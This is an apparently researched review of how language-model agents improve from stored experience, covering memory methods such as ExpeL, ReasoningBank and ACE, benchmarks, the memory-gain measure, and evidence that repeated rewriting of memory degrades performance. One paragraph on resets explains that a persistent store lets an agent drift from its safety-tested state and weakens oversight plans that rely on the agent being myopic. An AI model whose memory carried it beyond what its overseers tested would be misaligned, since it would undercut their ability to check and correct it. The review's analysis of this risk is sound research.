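# Measured gains and plateaus of experience-driven self-improvement in language-model agents

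## How an agent learns from stored experience, and how the gain is measured

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in steps, through tools or inside an environment, to complete a task. It might read a web page, click a link, read the next page, and so on until it issues a stop command or runs out of steps. The software around the model (the prompts, the tools, the control loop) is called the harness. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which ordinary use does not change. An agent that takes forty steps to find a shop's order history behind an unlabelled menu will therefore have to find it again when given a similar task an hour later.

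An agent usually learns from experience through a memory store. The harness saves some text or code from earlier tasks and gives it to the model before later ones, so the agent may improve without further training. The measured size and duration of the gain depend a good deal on which conditions are compared.

### The learning loop

One attempt at one task is an episode, and the full record of its observations, actions and outcome is a trajectory. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, set out the loop that most of these systems share. For an agent that works on a map website it goes roughly like this:

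1. The harness gives the agent a task, say to find the zip code of a museum.
2. The harness searches the store for entries that bear on the task and pastes them into the prompt. Many systems turn the task and the entries into vectors and take the nearest few. With a small store the harness can paste in everything.
3. The agent acts until the episode ends.
4. A checker, a hand-written rule or another language model decides whether the episode succeeded.
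5. A model, often the same one, reads the trajectory and the verdict and writes a new entry for the store. It may also merge, edit or delete older entries.
6. The next task arrives, and the agent meets it with a slightly different store.

The agent's weights stay the same across all tasks. Everything it learns is in the store, so emptying the store restores the original agent.

The verdict in step four is a weak point. Deployed agents often lack the checker that benchmarks provide, so many systems have a language model read the trajectory and guess whether the task succeeded. A wrong guess can put a wrong lesson into the store. Ye and colleagues found such judges so noisy that they gave their own agents the true outcome instead, so their tests presumably overstate slightly how much memory would help in deployment.

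### What the store holds

The simplest store holds raw trajectories, which the agent reads as worked examples. This keeps every detail, including the many that mattered only once. Alternatively, a model can infer something shorter. A lesson is a rule, summary, workflow or strategy that a model infers from one or more trajectories, such as "filter the order list by date before opening any order". A skill is a procedure, in instructions or code, that the agent can load and follow. Consolidation means rewriting trajectories or older lessons into new, shorter lessons. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from psychology to describe consolidation as turning episodic records into general facts and procedural skills.

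*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) points out that the important distinction for reliability is between observation and inference. A trajectory records what happened, while a lesson is a guess about what will work elsewhere and may hold only under conditions that the model failed to write down.

Six methods recur in this literature. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman et al., 2023) has a model write a short reflection after each failed attempt and keeps the last one to three. The agent reads these only when it retries the same task, so nothing carries over to other tasks.

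In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) aimed to carry lessons over to new tasks. A model compares successes with failures on training tasks and edits a list of insights, voting entries up or down and dropping any whose count reaches zero. On a new task, the agent reads the whole list and the most similar successful trajectories.

In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a model extracts the common steps from successful trajectories and stores them as routines called workflows. It replaces specific details with blanks, so "dry cat food" becomes a blank for a product name. The agent reads all the workflows for the website it is using and can build on them. For example, a routine for finding a place can become the first half of a routine for finding its zip code.

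*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores strategies instead of lists of steps. A model judges each episode and then writes several items from it, whether the episode was a success or a failure. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. Before the next task, the harness retrieves the items from the most similar past tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions.

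The remaining two methods differ mainly in how they revise the store. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) has a model rewrite one compact memory after each question, without access to the correct answer, and includes all of it with the next question. A variant first retrieves the three most similar earlier questions, then updates the memory before answering.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system designed to avoid losing detail through repeated rewriting. A model adds or amends separate bullets, each with counters for how often it helped or harmed, and ordinary code merges the changes. The agent reads the bullets as a playbook and marks those that proved useful or misleading.

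### In-context reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the usual form, which developers use to train models, an algorithm takes the rewards and computes a change to the weights that makes well-rewarded actions more probable. In-context reinforcement learning is improvement from past actions and their rewards that the model reads in its prompt, with no change to the weights. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's choice of action as a draw from

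π_θ(action | state, C)

where θ stands for the weights and C for the context, which can include the record of earlier episodes. Training changes θ. In-context learning changes only C. A change in C costs no more than some extra reading, disappears when someone deletes the text, and has to fit in the prompt. It also lacks the mechanical push that training gives: no algorithm lowers the probability of a failed action, so the model has to take the hint from a number on the page.

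Researchers disagree about whether general-purpose language models use recorded rewards to improve. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models their earlier attempts at a task together with the reward for each, and the attempts improved as the record grew. Performance dropped when they left the rewards out, and they concluded that something like reinforcement learning happens as the model processes its input.

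Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested the role of the reward more directly. Their model, Qwen-3.5-9B, made repeated attempts at programming problems and at tasks in a text-based science simulator. They labelled its past attempts with true rewards, inverted rewards, random rewards or none. The model did better under every labelling than with no record of past attempts, and its performance curves were similar under all four. They then held the past attempts fixed and tested six models on 60 programming problems. True rewards beat both random and inverted rewards in only 14 of the 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, there was no improvement over a model with an empty prompt.

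Imitation seems to account for most of what was left. When the model was shown its own worst attempt with no reward attached, it reproduced that attempt 3.1 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Adding the true low reward lowered the rate only to 2.5 percent, so a stored failure can serve as an example to copy. The result covers small and mid-range models that read raw trajectories from the same task, and larger models may use rewards better. It also gives some reason to prefer written lessons, because the copying disappeared when Kwon and colleagues replaced the trajectories with Reflexion-style summaries.

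### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on memory comes from six benchmarks.

- WebArena has 812 tasks on simulated websites, among them a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a map. People complete about 78 percent of them.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a written request.
- ALFWorld sets household chores in a text-only home, such as chilling a tomato in the fridge.
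- ScienceWorld is a text simulation of an elementary science curriculum, in which the agent moves between rooms and handles objects.
- AppWorld asks for everyday digital chores across simulated apps such as email and file storage, which the agent carries out by writing code.
- SWE-bench Verified takes real issues from 12 open-source Python projects and runs tests to check the agent's fix.

### Two test designs

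In a task stream, the agent works through a sequence of tasks, the harness updates the store after each task or batch, and every task counts towards the score. This setup is close to deployment. The score includes the early tasks, when the store is nearly empty, and reflects any damage from bad lessons the agent picks up.

It is hard to tell from a stream when learning happens, because the tasks and the store change together. If success falls in the second half, the memory may have gone bad or the tasks may have become harder, and only a no-memory run over the same tasks can separate the two. Averages also hide the timing and size of changes. If a store adds nothing for the first 50 tasks and ten points for the next 50, the average gain over the stream is five points. If an agent succeeds on 60 percent of its first 80 tasks and 50 percent of its last 20, the running average, which many learning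 curves plot, falls only from 60 to 58 percent.

The order of tasks matters too, because it determines which lessons the agent has when it needs them. Ye and colleagues shuffle the order for this reason. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements: a separate store for each benchmark, one store that passes through the benchmarks in turn, and one store for a stream that mixes all the benchmarks. *SEA-Eval* (2026) uses sequences of five tasks. Some of these sequences put unrelated tasks between repetitions of a target task to test whether the agent retains a skill.

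The other design builds the store on one set of tasks, freezes it, and tests the agent on held-out tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* repeats this for ten rounds, adding training tasks each time and retesting the agent on the same held-out tasks, so any change in score between rounds must come from the store or from chance. Freezing the store also allows repeated test runs, because no run can change the store for the next.

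*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) controls the history an agent learns from. It took coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave the agent a set of earlier tasks from the same project. In one condition, all the earlier tasks were relevant to the target task, and in another, unrelated tasks were mixed in. With an ordinary stream of tasks, researchers can't tell whether a memory store handles relevant experience badly or never received any.

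A test with a frozen store does not measure how well the agent would perform if it kept writing to the store as it worked. The result also holds only for held-out tasks of the kind the researchers chose. If those tasks closely resemble the training tasks, an agent with a store of memorised answers will score well, and the score will be weak evidence of more general improvement.

### The memory gain

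Both designs feed the same formula:

memory gain = success rate with the memory store − success rate of the no-memory baseline

The gain is the agent's score with accumulated experience minus its baseline score, in percentage points. The baseline uses the same model in the same harness on the same tasks, with nothing carried over between episodes. Yan and colleagues use this measure and interpret a negative value as interference from the accumulated experience.

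Take 100 tasks of which the baseline solves 50. With the store switched on, the agent rescues 10 of the 50 failures and spoils 4 of the 50 successes, so it now solves 56:

memory gain = 100 × (rescued − spoiled) / tasks = 100 × (10 − 4) / 100 = 6 points

A different store might rescue 30 tasks and harm 24. Its gain would also be 6 points, but nearly half of the tasks that used to work would now fail, and a user would notice. Chen and colleagues therefore report rescues and harms separately, as shares of all tasks. The gain is the share rescued minus the share harmed.

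The six-point gain on 100 tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because only fourteen tasks changed result, ten for the better and four for the worse. If the store had no effect and each of the fourteen was equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time. Yan and colleagues sampled 50 tasks per benchmark, so a single task moves the score by two points, and they averaged over three random orders to compensate.

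Even without a memory store, an agent can fail some tasks in one run and solve them in the next, because the model samples its actions partly at random. Chen and colleagues selected 133 tasks that their agent had failed in at least two of three runs without memory, then ran it on them again, still without memory. It solved 35 percent of them. If they had added a store for that run and attributed every success to it, they would have credited memory with many successes that were due to chance. They therefore used the fresh runs without memory as their baseline.

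The baseline also has to use the same instructions as the memory agent. Suzgun and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, and report a rise from 10 percent to 99 percent. Their fuller prompt with an empty memory reached 19 percent, so the prompt accounts for nine of the 89 points and the stored experience for 80. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used another control for their games, a strategy that the model wrote from the rules alone before playing. If that strategy helps as much as one drawn from play, experience has added nothing.

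Relative improvements must be converted to points before they go into the formula. *Agent Workflow Memory* reports a 51.1 percent relative improvement on WebArena, which is a rise of 12 points, from 23.5 to 35.5. In the toy case, a gain of 6 points is a relative improvement of 12 percent.

### Three things called a plateau

A plateau is the point where further experience no longer raises performance. A curve can flatten for at least three reasons, which call for different responses.

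The agent may have stopped learning. It still fails many tasks, but new episodes add nothing to the store that would help with them, perhaps because the new lessons repeat earlier ones or because the remaining failures have causes that stored lessons can't fix. In that case, more experience of the same kind won't help, but a better way of writing or retrieving lessons might improve performance again.

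A curve can also flatten because the benchmark has little room left for improvement. The gain can never exceed 100 minus the baseline, so an agent that solves 90 percent of tasks unaided can gain at most ten points. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, one model with Reflexion reached 98 percent on ALFWorld, which left at most two points for any later improvement. Leaked answers can also raise the baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, Chen and colleagues' agent had open web access, often found the published fixes online, and solved 93 percent of the tasks with no memory. After they blocked those sources, the figure fell to 73 percent, which left more room to measure a gain. A flat curve near the ceiling is therefore not evidence that learning has stopped, and harder tasks are needed to test whether it has.

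The third possibility is that gains and losses cancel. Suppose the toy agent goes on learning until its stored lessons make it succeed on 16 tasks it would otherwise fail and fail on 10 it would otherwise complete. The net gain is still 6 points, so the curve is flat, even though the lessons now help on more tasks and hurt on more tasks than before. Better retrieval, or a check on whether a lesson applies to the task at hand, might then raise the net gain by preventing some of the losses.

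To distinguish these cases, we need the success rate, the baseline, the number of remaining failures, and the counts of rescued and spoiled tasks at each stage. Many learning curves are reported without those counts. On WebArena's map site, the running success rate of Agent Workflow Memory climbed for about 40 tasks and then levelled off far below 100 percent. The plateau was therefore not a ceiling in the benchmark, but we can't tell from the curve whether the agent had stopped learning or had begun to lose as much as it gained.

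### Why resets matter for safety

Safety researchers care whether a harness resets an agent between episodes because a reset returns the agent to the state that its developers tested. Each episode then starts from the same weights and prompt, without any wrong conclusions the agent drew in the last one. With a persistent store, an agent starting its five-hundredth task may behave differently from the one that passed the safety tests, and Ye and colleagues warn that early mistakes can cascade unnoticed. A store also lets an agent's actions affect later episodes, which matters for any plan that relies on the agent being myopic, meaning that it ignores effects beyond the current episode when it chooses what to do. The memory gain is a useful but incomplete guide to how far an agent has moved from its tested state, because a store that turns 30 failures into successes and 30 successes into failures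 has a gain of zero despite changing the outcome of 60 tasks.

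## The view that stored experience is a working means of improvement

Researchers who build memory stores start by criticizing agents that lack them. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) write that agents "have amnesia" and will keep repeating a mistake until someone rewrites their prompts.

Giving a model a store of experience takes fewer resources than training it. Training requires data, computing power and access to the weights, which companies that sell closed models do not release. A store works through the prompt, so anyone who can send text to a model can give it one.

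People can also read the lessons. Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, describe an agent that tried to reschedule a calendar event by creating a new one but left the old one in place. It then wrote itself a rule to create the replacement, delete the original and check the calendar. When a later task involved replacing a month of wine tastings, the agent cited the rule and deleted each original. People can edit such a rule, which is much harder with a change spread over billions of weights. Fang and colleagues also link each lesson to the episode it came from, so an engineer can trace bad advice to its source.

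The most ambitious claim is that the gains compound. Wang and colleagues, who devised Agent Workflow Memory, describe a "snowball effect" in which simple workflows become parts of harder ones. Ouyang and colleagues call experience "a new scaling dimension", meaning that more of it should keep improving performance. There is much less evidence for compounding than for the claim that stored experience helps at all.

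### Web tasks

Reflexion was an early success in 2023. Its agents solved 130 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld over 12 rounds of attempts. But they were retrying the same tasks in the same rooms, so a useful reflection could simply record the location of an object, such as a tomato.

Agent Workflow Memory carried lessons from one task to the next. Its 12-point gain on WebArena with GPT-4 probably understates the effect, because the baseline agent saw both the page's HTML code and a simplified outline of the page, while the agent with workflows saw only the outline. When Wang and colleagues ran the baseline on the outline alone, it solved 15.0 percent of the tasks, against 35.5 percent with workflows.

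Many WebArena tasks come from shared templates, so a workflow might help only because the next task repeats an earlier one with a different product name. To check this, Wang and colleagues picked one task at random from each template, about 200 in all. The success rate still rose from 20.5 to 33.2 percent with workflows.

The gain was much smaller with a better model. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, reran the method on all 812 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and success rose from 32.7 to 36.3 percent. Their own method reached 40.4 percent, about twice the gain. It stores skills as short Python functions, such as one that searches for a product. To test each function, it replays the original task with the function in place of the corresponding clicks, and discards the function if the task no longer succeeds. This method was more selective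 about what it stored. Only 16 percent of attempts to add a skill passed, while the text-based method added a workflow 31 percent of the time.

ReasoningBank, which stores strategies, produced the largest gains of this group on recent models. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map site because of technical problems. Success rose from 46.7 to 53.9 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 40.5 to 48.8 with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 41.7 to 46.3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 54.0 to 57.4 percent. A version of Agent Workflow Memory in the same WebArena set-up raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate by 0.9 points and lowered Claude's by 0.9.

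Ouyang and colleagues credit much of the difference to learning from failures. On the shopping site with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent scored 46.5 percent with a store built from successes alone and 49.7 percent with lessons from failures added. Adding failures to the workflow method lowered its score, perhaps because a failed sequence of steps is more useful as a source of warnings than as something to copy.

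The agent also took fewer steps, averaging 7.4 per task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, down from 8.8. On the shopping site, most of the reduction came on tasks that the agent solved, so it was not just giving up sooner. Writing and judging lessons uses extra tokens, the units of text that model providers bill for, but the shorter episodes offset about two-fifths of them, so total token use rose by about 4 percent.

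### App and tool-use tasks

ACE, the system that keeps a playbook of separate bullets, produced a similar gain on AppWorld. Zhang and colleagues tested it with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, and averaged four AppWorld scores. The baseline average was 34.6. A playbook written in advance raised it to 40.5 when the model that wrote the lessons was given the true outcomes, and to 39.4 when it was not. A playbook that kept growing during the test, also without the true outcomes, raised it to 42.2.

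Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025) designed ReMe, the system in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, to keep bad advice from building up in the store. ReMe counts how often the harness retrieves each lesson and how often the task then succeeds. Once the harness has retrieved a lesson five times, it deletes the lesson if half or fewer of those tasks succeeded. They tested ReMe with three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on AppWorld and on BFCL-V3, a benchmark that tests whether models call software tools correctly over several turns of conversation.

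ReMe has two versions. The version whose store was frozen before the test gained 2 to 4 points on AppWorld and 1.5 to 4 on BFCL-V3. The version that kept learning during the test gained 10 to 15 points on AppWorld; with Qwen3-32B, success rose from 27.2 to 42.0 percent. This version also retries failed tasks up to three times in search of a useful lesson, so it spends more effort on the test tasks than the baseline does. The frozen version is therefore the cleaner test of whether old lessons help with new tasks.

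Cao and colleagues' main claim, that memory lets a small model beat a larger one, holds only partly. Qwen3-8B with ReMe solved 55.0 percent of tasks at least once in four tries, just above the 54.7 percent of Qwen3-14B without memory. Averaged over single attempts, the smaller model was slightly behind, at 34.9 percent against 35.6. The evidence is stronger for the next larger pair of models, where Qwen3-14B with ReMe averaged 44.7 percent and Qwen3-32B without memory averaged 40.9.

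ReMe provides a rare and useful error count for Qwen3-8B on BFCL-V3. At least in this test, the net gain came with few new failures, as the method solved 17 tasks that the baseline had failed and failed only 2 that the baseline had solved.

### Held-out tests from 2026

Several papers from 2026 use held-out tasks. Fang and colleagues, using GPT-4.1, collected lessons from AppWorld's training and development tasks and tested them on the 168 held-out tasks. Success rose from 69.6 to 73.2 percent, a gain of six tasks. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, usually of three variants each, and counts a scenario as solved only if the agent completes every variant. On this measure the gain was much larger, from 50.0 to 64.3 percent. The paper's abstract highlights a relative increase of 149 percent on the hardest scenarios, but there are only about 21 of these, and the number solved rose from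 four to ten.

Four of the five methods tested for choosing which lessons to show beat the baseline on individual tasks. The fifth, which drew only on the three most similar past tasks, scored about three points below it.

Allard and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on Gaia2, which simulates a phone with 12 apps. Gaia2's tasks are divided among "universes" that share the apps but have different contacts, files and calendars. The agent gathered lessons in eight universes and attempted 76 tasks in two others, so it couldn't gain by remembering someone's email address. With the lessons, its success rate rose from 48.3 percent without memory to 56.1 percent, averaged over three runs. Showing it whole past trajectories instead of lessons gave 46.4 percent, slightly worse than no memory.

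In both papers, memory seems to have helped agents more by making them consistent than by enabling them to solve new tasks. In Allard and colleagues' test, the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs rose by 8 to 11 points, more than the share it solved at least once. The large gain on Fang and colleagues' scenarios fits the same pattern. Consistency is still valuable, because a user who hands over the same chore every week cares whether it works every time.

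The most thorough of these papers removes the need for training tasks. In *Daedalus*, Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026) have one agent explore an environment and invent tasks for a second agent to attempt. When the second agent fails, another model writes a lesson from the failure, and the second agent tries again with the lesson in its prompt. The system accepts the lesson only after three successes in a row. If the task is too easy or too hard, the explorer revises it. At the end, a model merges the accepted lessons into one list, which the agent reads at the start of every test task.

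Edy and colleagues also reran several older methods with the same models. They gave those methods the benchmarks' own training tasks, which Daedalus did not use. The table shows success rates on held-out tasks from AppWorld, the retail part of τ²-bench (simulated customer service) and the operations part of AutomationBench (business workflows), with the memory gain in brackets.

| Memory | AppWorld | τ²-bench retail | AutomationBench |
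|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3 | 57.5 | 31.7 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.0 (+3.7) | 64.0 (+6.5) | 19.1 (−12.6) |
| Experiential Reflective Learning | 58.6 (+14.3) | 64.0 (+6.5) | 33.4 (+1.7) |
| ExpeL | 59.0 (+14.7) | 67.0 (+9.5) | 42.6 (+10.9) |
| ACE | 60.5 (+16.2) | 70.5 (+13.0) | 26.3 (−5.4) |
| Daedalus | 60.2 (+15.9) | 67.5 (+10.0) | 36.0 (+4.3) |

Every method in the table helped on AppWorld and τ²-bench, often by a lot, which is probably the best single piece of evidence for the optimistic view. AutoGuide, an older method that is not in the table and looks up guidelines at every step, helped on τ²-bench but scored 44.0 percent on AppWorld, about the same as no memory. Results on AutomationBench were mixed, with ACE and ReasoningBank lowering scores. ExpeL, the oldest method in the table, scored highest there, and Daedalus's gain was only slightly larger than the noise between runs.

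Daedalus's lessons also helped models that had not produced them. Lessons from Qwen models raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on AppWorld by 16.8 points, about as much as lessons from its own model family. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already solved 80.6 percent of the tasks, gained between 3 and 8 points, depending on which model produced the lessons.

### How much of the gain is self-improvement

In Edy and colleagues' main tests, a larger model wrote the lessons for a small agent. On AppWorld, GPT-5.4 wrote them for GPT-5.4-mini, which gained 15.9 points. The gain fell to 6.9 points when GPT-5.4-mini did every job itself, so more than half of the headline gain depended on the stronger model. The other methods in the table had the same help. Cao and colleagues found a smaller effect on BFCL-V3, where Qwen3-8B did 3.3 points better when Qwen3-32B wrote its lessons.

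*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The small model Qwen 2.5-7B had a success rate of 29.9 percent on ALFWorld without examples and 83.6 percent when given past trajectories. A scripted expert produced those trajectories, so the agent was learning from a teacher's experience rather than its own. The result shows that a good record can greatly help a weak model, but not that the model could have produced such a record.

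The best models have no stronger model to write their lessons, so results in which one model does everything, including writing the lessons, are a better guide to how much they would gain from stored experience. These results include ReasoningBank's gains of 5 to 8 points on WebArena and the even smaller gains of frozen ReMe.

### Whether the rewards help

Song and colleagues' experiment is still the most direct evidence that rewards in the prompt improve later attempts, though Kwon and colleagues' results with random and inverted rewards count against interpreting it broadly. A few of the memory papers add some indirect evidence, because they varied the information the system received about success and failure.

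Allard and colleagues found the largest effect. When the agent had to guess whether it had succeeded, it guessed correctly 70 percent of the time, and success on the test tasks dropped from 56.1 to 51.2 percent, a loss of over half of the gain.

Cao and colleagues used outcomes to filter the lessons an agent stored. With Qwen3-8B on BFCL-V3, the success rate was 40.3 percent at baseline and 44.5 percent with a frozen store. When the agent kept adding lessons from every new episode, success fell to 40.8 percent, erasing nearly all the benefit of the original store. When it added lessons only from successful episodes, success was 44.3 percent.

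Knowing the true outcomes mattered less in the other two papers. It raised the score of ACE's pre-written playbook by about one point. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy and found that success rates were similar when the judge was 70 to 90 percent accurate and highest when it was 100 percent accurate. Their real judge was right 72.7 percent of the time on the shopping site.

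On balance, knowing the outcome seems to help, though how much depends on the system. In these systems, the outcome mostly affects performance before the next task begins, by shaping what a model writes down or what the harness keeps. If an agent does better after reading "resolve names to email addresses first", ordinary instruction-following is enough to explain the improvement. These results support learning from outcomes, but they do not show that models carry out reinforcement learning as they read.

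### Runs, judges and learning curves

The early web results appear to rest on single runs. Ye and colleagues note that this was normal practice for web agents, and they found little or no gain when they ran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank repeatedly with a newer model. If tasks were independent, the difference between two runs of 684 tasks would have a standard error of roughly 2.7 points, so ReasoningBank's 7.2-point gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro would be hard to explain by chance. For Agent Workflow Memory's 3.6-point gain with Claude, the standard error would be roughly 2.4 points, so chance is a serious possibility. The tasks are not really independent, because one bad early lesson can affect many later tasks, so the true uncertainty may well be larger.

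Later papers are better on this. Cao and colleagues and Allard and colleagues averaged three runs, and Edy and colleagues averaged five. However, Edy and colleagues built only one store for each method and benchmark and tested it five times. Their error bars therefore leave out random variation in how the lessons were written, and a second store built the same way might do noticeably better or worse.

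The use of model judges casts only limited doubt on the main reported scores. In Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank and Daedalus, a judge decides what goes into the store, but the benchmark's own checker decides whether the agent passed the test. A lenient judge can fill the store with bad lessons, which would tend to lower the reported score. Judges also do better with clear criteria. Daedalus's judge works from a list of success conditions, and 94 percent of the AppWorld attempts it passed also passed the official checker.

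The weakest part of the case is the claim that gains compound. Most of these papers compare an agent that stores experience to one that doesn't, and don't show how performance changes as experience accumulates. Wang et al. and Ouyang et al. each plot success over a stream of tasks on a single website, but they plot it as a running average, which is slow to show a change.

Allard and colleagues tested compounding more directly. In their main experiment, the agent gathered its lessons without reading any earlier ones. In a second version, it used its lessons as it went, as a deployed agent would. This raised success on the search tasks used for learning from 53.8 to 59.9 percent. But on new tasks, the agent succeeded 50.7 percent of the time with the finished store, compared with 56.1 percent with the store from the main experiment. Allard and colleagues suggest that an agent with guidance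 makes fewer basic mistakes, so it writes fewer lessons about the mistakes a new task is likely to provoke.

Edy and colleagues give the clearest curve because they tested the store at several points as practice sessions accumulated. On AppWorld, the first five sessions produced more than half of the gain, and success peaked at 60.2 percent after 90 sessions. It then fell to 53.7 percent by 140 sessions as the store grew. The researchers traced part of the loss to the merging step, which misstated when some lessons applied. With the larger store, success was still nine points higher than with no memory.

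## The view that memory peaks early and then does harm

Edy and colleagues could count Daedalus as a success despite its late decline on AppWorld. Other researchers treat that kind of decline as the main finding. They think an agent that keeps reworking its stored lessons improves for a while, then loses the improvement, and may end up worse than if it had stored nothing.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues, who designed ACE, saw an abrupt case when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, which they called context collapse. At the 60th update, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next update, the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent scored with no memory.

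The fullest statement of the view is *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, which Zhang et al. (with a different lead author from ACE's) published in May 2026. They argue that consolidation itself is at fault, at least as current models do it, and that ACE has the same problem. A 2026 survey, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, cites their finding as evidence that repeatedly rewriting a memory first raises and then lowers its value.

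### The same experience on different schedules

A learning curve may fall because the agent had poor episodes to learn from. To rule this out, *Useful Memories* held a set of useful trajectories fixed and varied only the schedule on which a model consolidated them. The model read all of them in one pass, read them one task type at a time, or received them in small batches and revised its existing lessons after each batch. Any difference between the resulting memory stores must therefore come from the schedule or from chance.

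Streaming performed worst. On ScienceWorld, performance peaked near the 20th update and then declined through the 100th. On WebShop, the success rate was 0.64 with a memory store based on 8 examples and 0.20 with one based on 128, about the same as with no memory.

The ALFWorld runs show most clearly what went wrong inside the memory store. GPT-5.4 first wrote ten general lessons from 768 successful trajectories. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, then rewrote the store 200 times, reading six more trajectories each time and keeping at most 50 entries. Three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 attempted 48 household tasks with different versions of the store. The smallest solved 15 tasks without memory, 35 with the store after 20 updates, and 15 again after 200. The largest solved 19 without memory and 41 with the original ten lessons. It solved fewer than 41 with every rewritten version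 tested, and 22 with the final one.

After 20 updates, the memory entries were varied and specific. They included the advice that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without first putting it inside. After 200 updates, that advice was gone. Of the 38 remaining entries, 21 began with nearly the same instruction to light the target with the desk lamp, which matters for only 8 of the 48 tasks, and two entries were identical. In another run, the model merged 50 entries into one in a single update, and the largest Qwen model dropped from 37 solved tasks to 24.

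### Problems the model could already solve

The team built ARC-AGI Stream as a more controlled test. In ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver works out from example pairs the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. The team wrote a generator that makes puzzles of this kind by combining one of six ways of picking out objects, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, with one of seven changes, such as recolouring or shifting them. The model answers with a Python function, and its prompt contains every lesson in the store.

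The paper's best-known result comes from 19 of these puzzles, all of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model went through the 19 puzzles ten times with the correct solutions provided, updating its lessons as it went. When it attempted the puzzles again with those lessons in its prompt, it solved only about 54 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 54 percent as the failure rate, but the body gives about 46 percent.) When the model consolidated the same material in one pass, it still solved 18 of the 19.

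One puzzle from outside the set illustrates the damage. After ten passes, the store held a single lesson: find the frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever is inside. The new puzzle only required erasing every object of one colour. With the lesson in its prompt, GPT-5.4 treated an object of that colour as the frame, applied every step of the lesson and produced an empty grid. It failed all ten test grids, which it had passed without memory.

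The reported drop looks smaller in repeat runs. Over ten runs on the 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0 percent with the one-pass store and 55.8 percent with the streamed one, a gap of 14 points between the schedules, compared with about 40 in the original run. The starting figure of 100 percent is also doubtful, because the team chose puzzles that had already been solved, and a model that samples its answers will miss some of them on a second try.

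The team then widened the test to the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory, where its average without memory was 58.5 percent. If the original 19 puzzles were among these 33, they can't have averaged more than about 65 percent in those runs, since the other 14 averaged at least 50. Most of the fall from 100 to 54 percent could then come from how the team picked the puzzles.

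The wider test provides better evidence of harm. With streamed consolidation, accuracy was 55.1 percent after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5 percent after ten. The selection of puzzles can't explain that decline, because both figures come from runs with memory, and the decline is large compared with the variation between runs. Selection probably does slightly inflate the no-memory figure of 58.5 percent, but it can't explain the whole 20-point gap between that figure and accuracy after ten passes. GPT-5.4 had also solved each of the 33 puzzles at least once in ten tries without memory, but after ten passes it never solved 13 of them.

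### Agents in charge of their own memory

A better model might manage its memory more sensibly if given free control over it. The team tested this with OpenCode, a harness for coding agents, and set each model to its maximum reasoning budget. The agents could inspect, revise and delete entries as they liked across 400 updates on ARC-AGI Stream. The table shows the percentage of 50 test puzzles each agent solved.

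| Model | No memory | Peak | Update at peak | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

All four models peaked early, but this is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because a peak can't be lower than the final score and any noisy curve will appear to decline from its peak. In the team's repeated experiments on this stream, the standard deviation between runs was mostly between 3 and 7 points. The 22-point falls of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are hard to attribute to chance, but chance could more plausibly explain the 10- and 12-point falls of the other two models.

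The evidence that memory ends up doing harm is weaker still. By the end, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved five fewer puzzles than they did without memory, GLM 5.2 solved the same number, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved four more. At its best, GPT-5.5 solved only one more puzzle than it did without memory, so it had almost no improvement to lose.

The team also ran seven published memory systems with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5. Every system fell from its peak in at least one setting, but the size of the drop varied widely. On AppWorld, ACE dropped 50 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 with Claude. On WebShop with Claude, no system dropped more than 8 points, and one did not drop.

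### How good episodes turn into bad lessons
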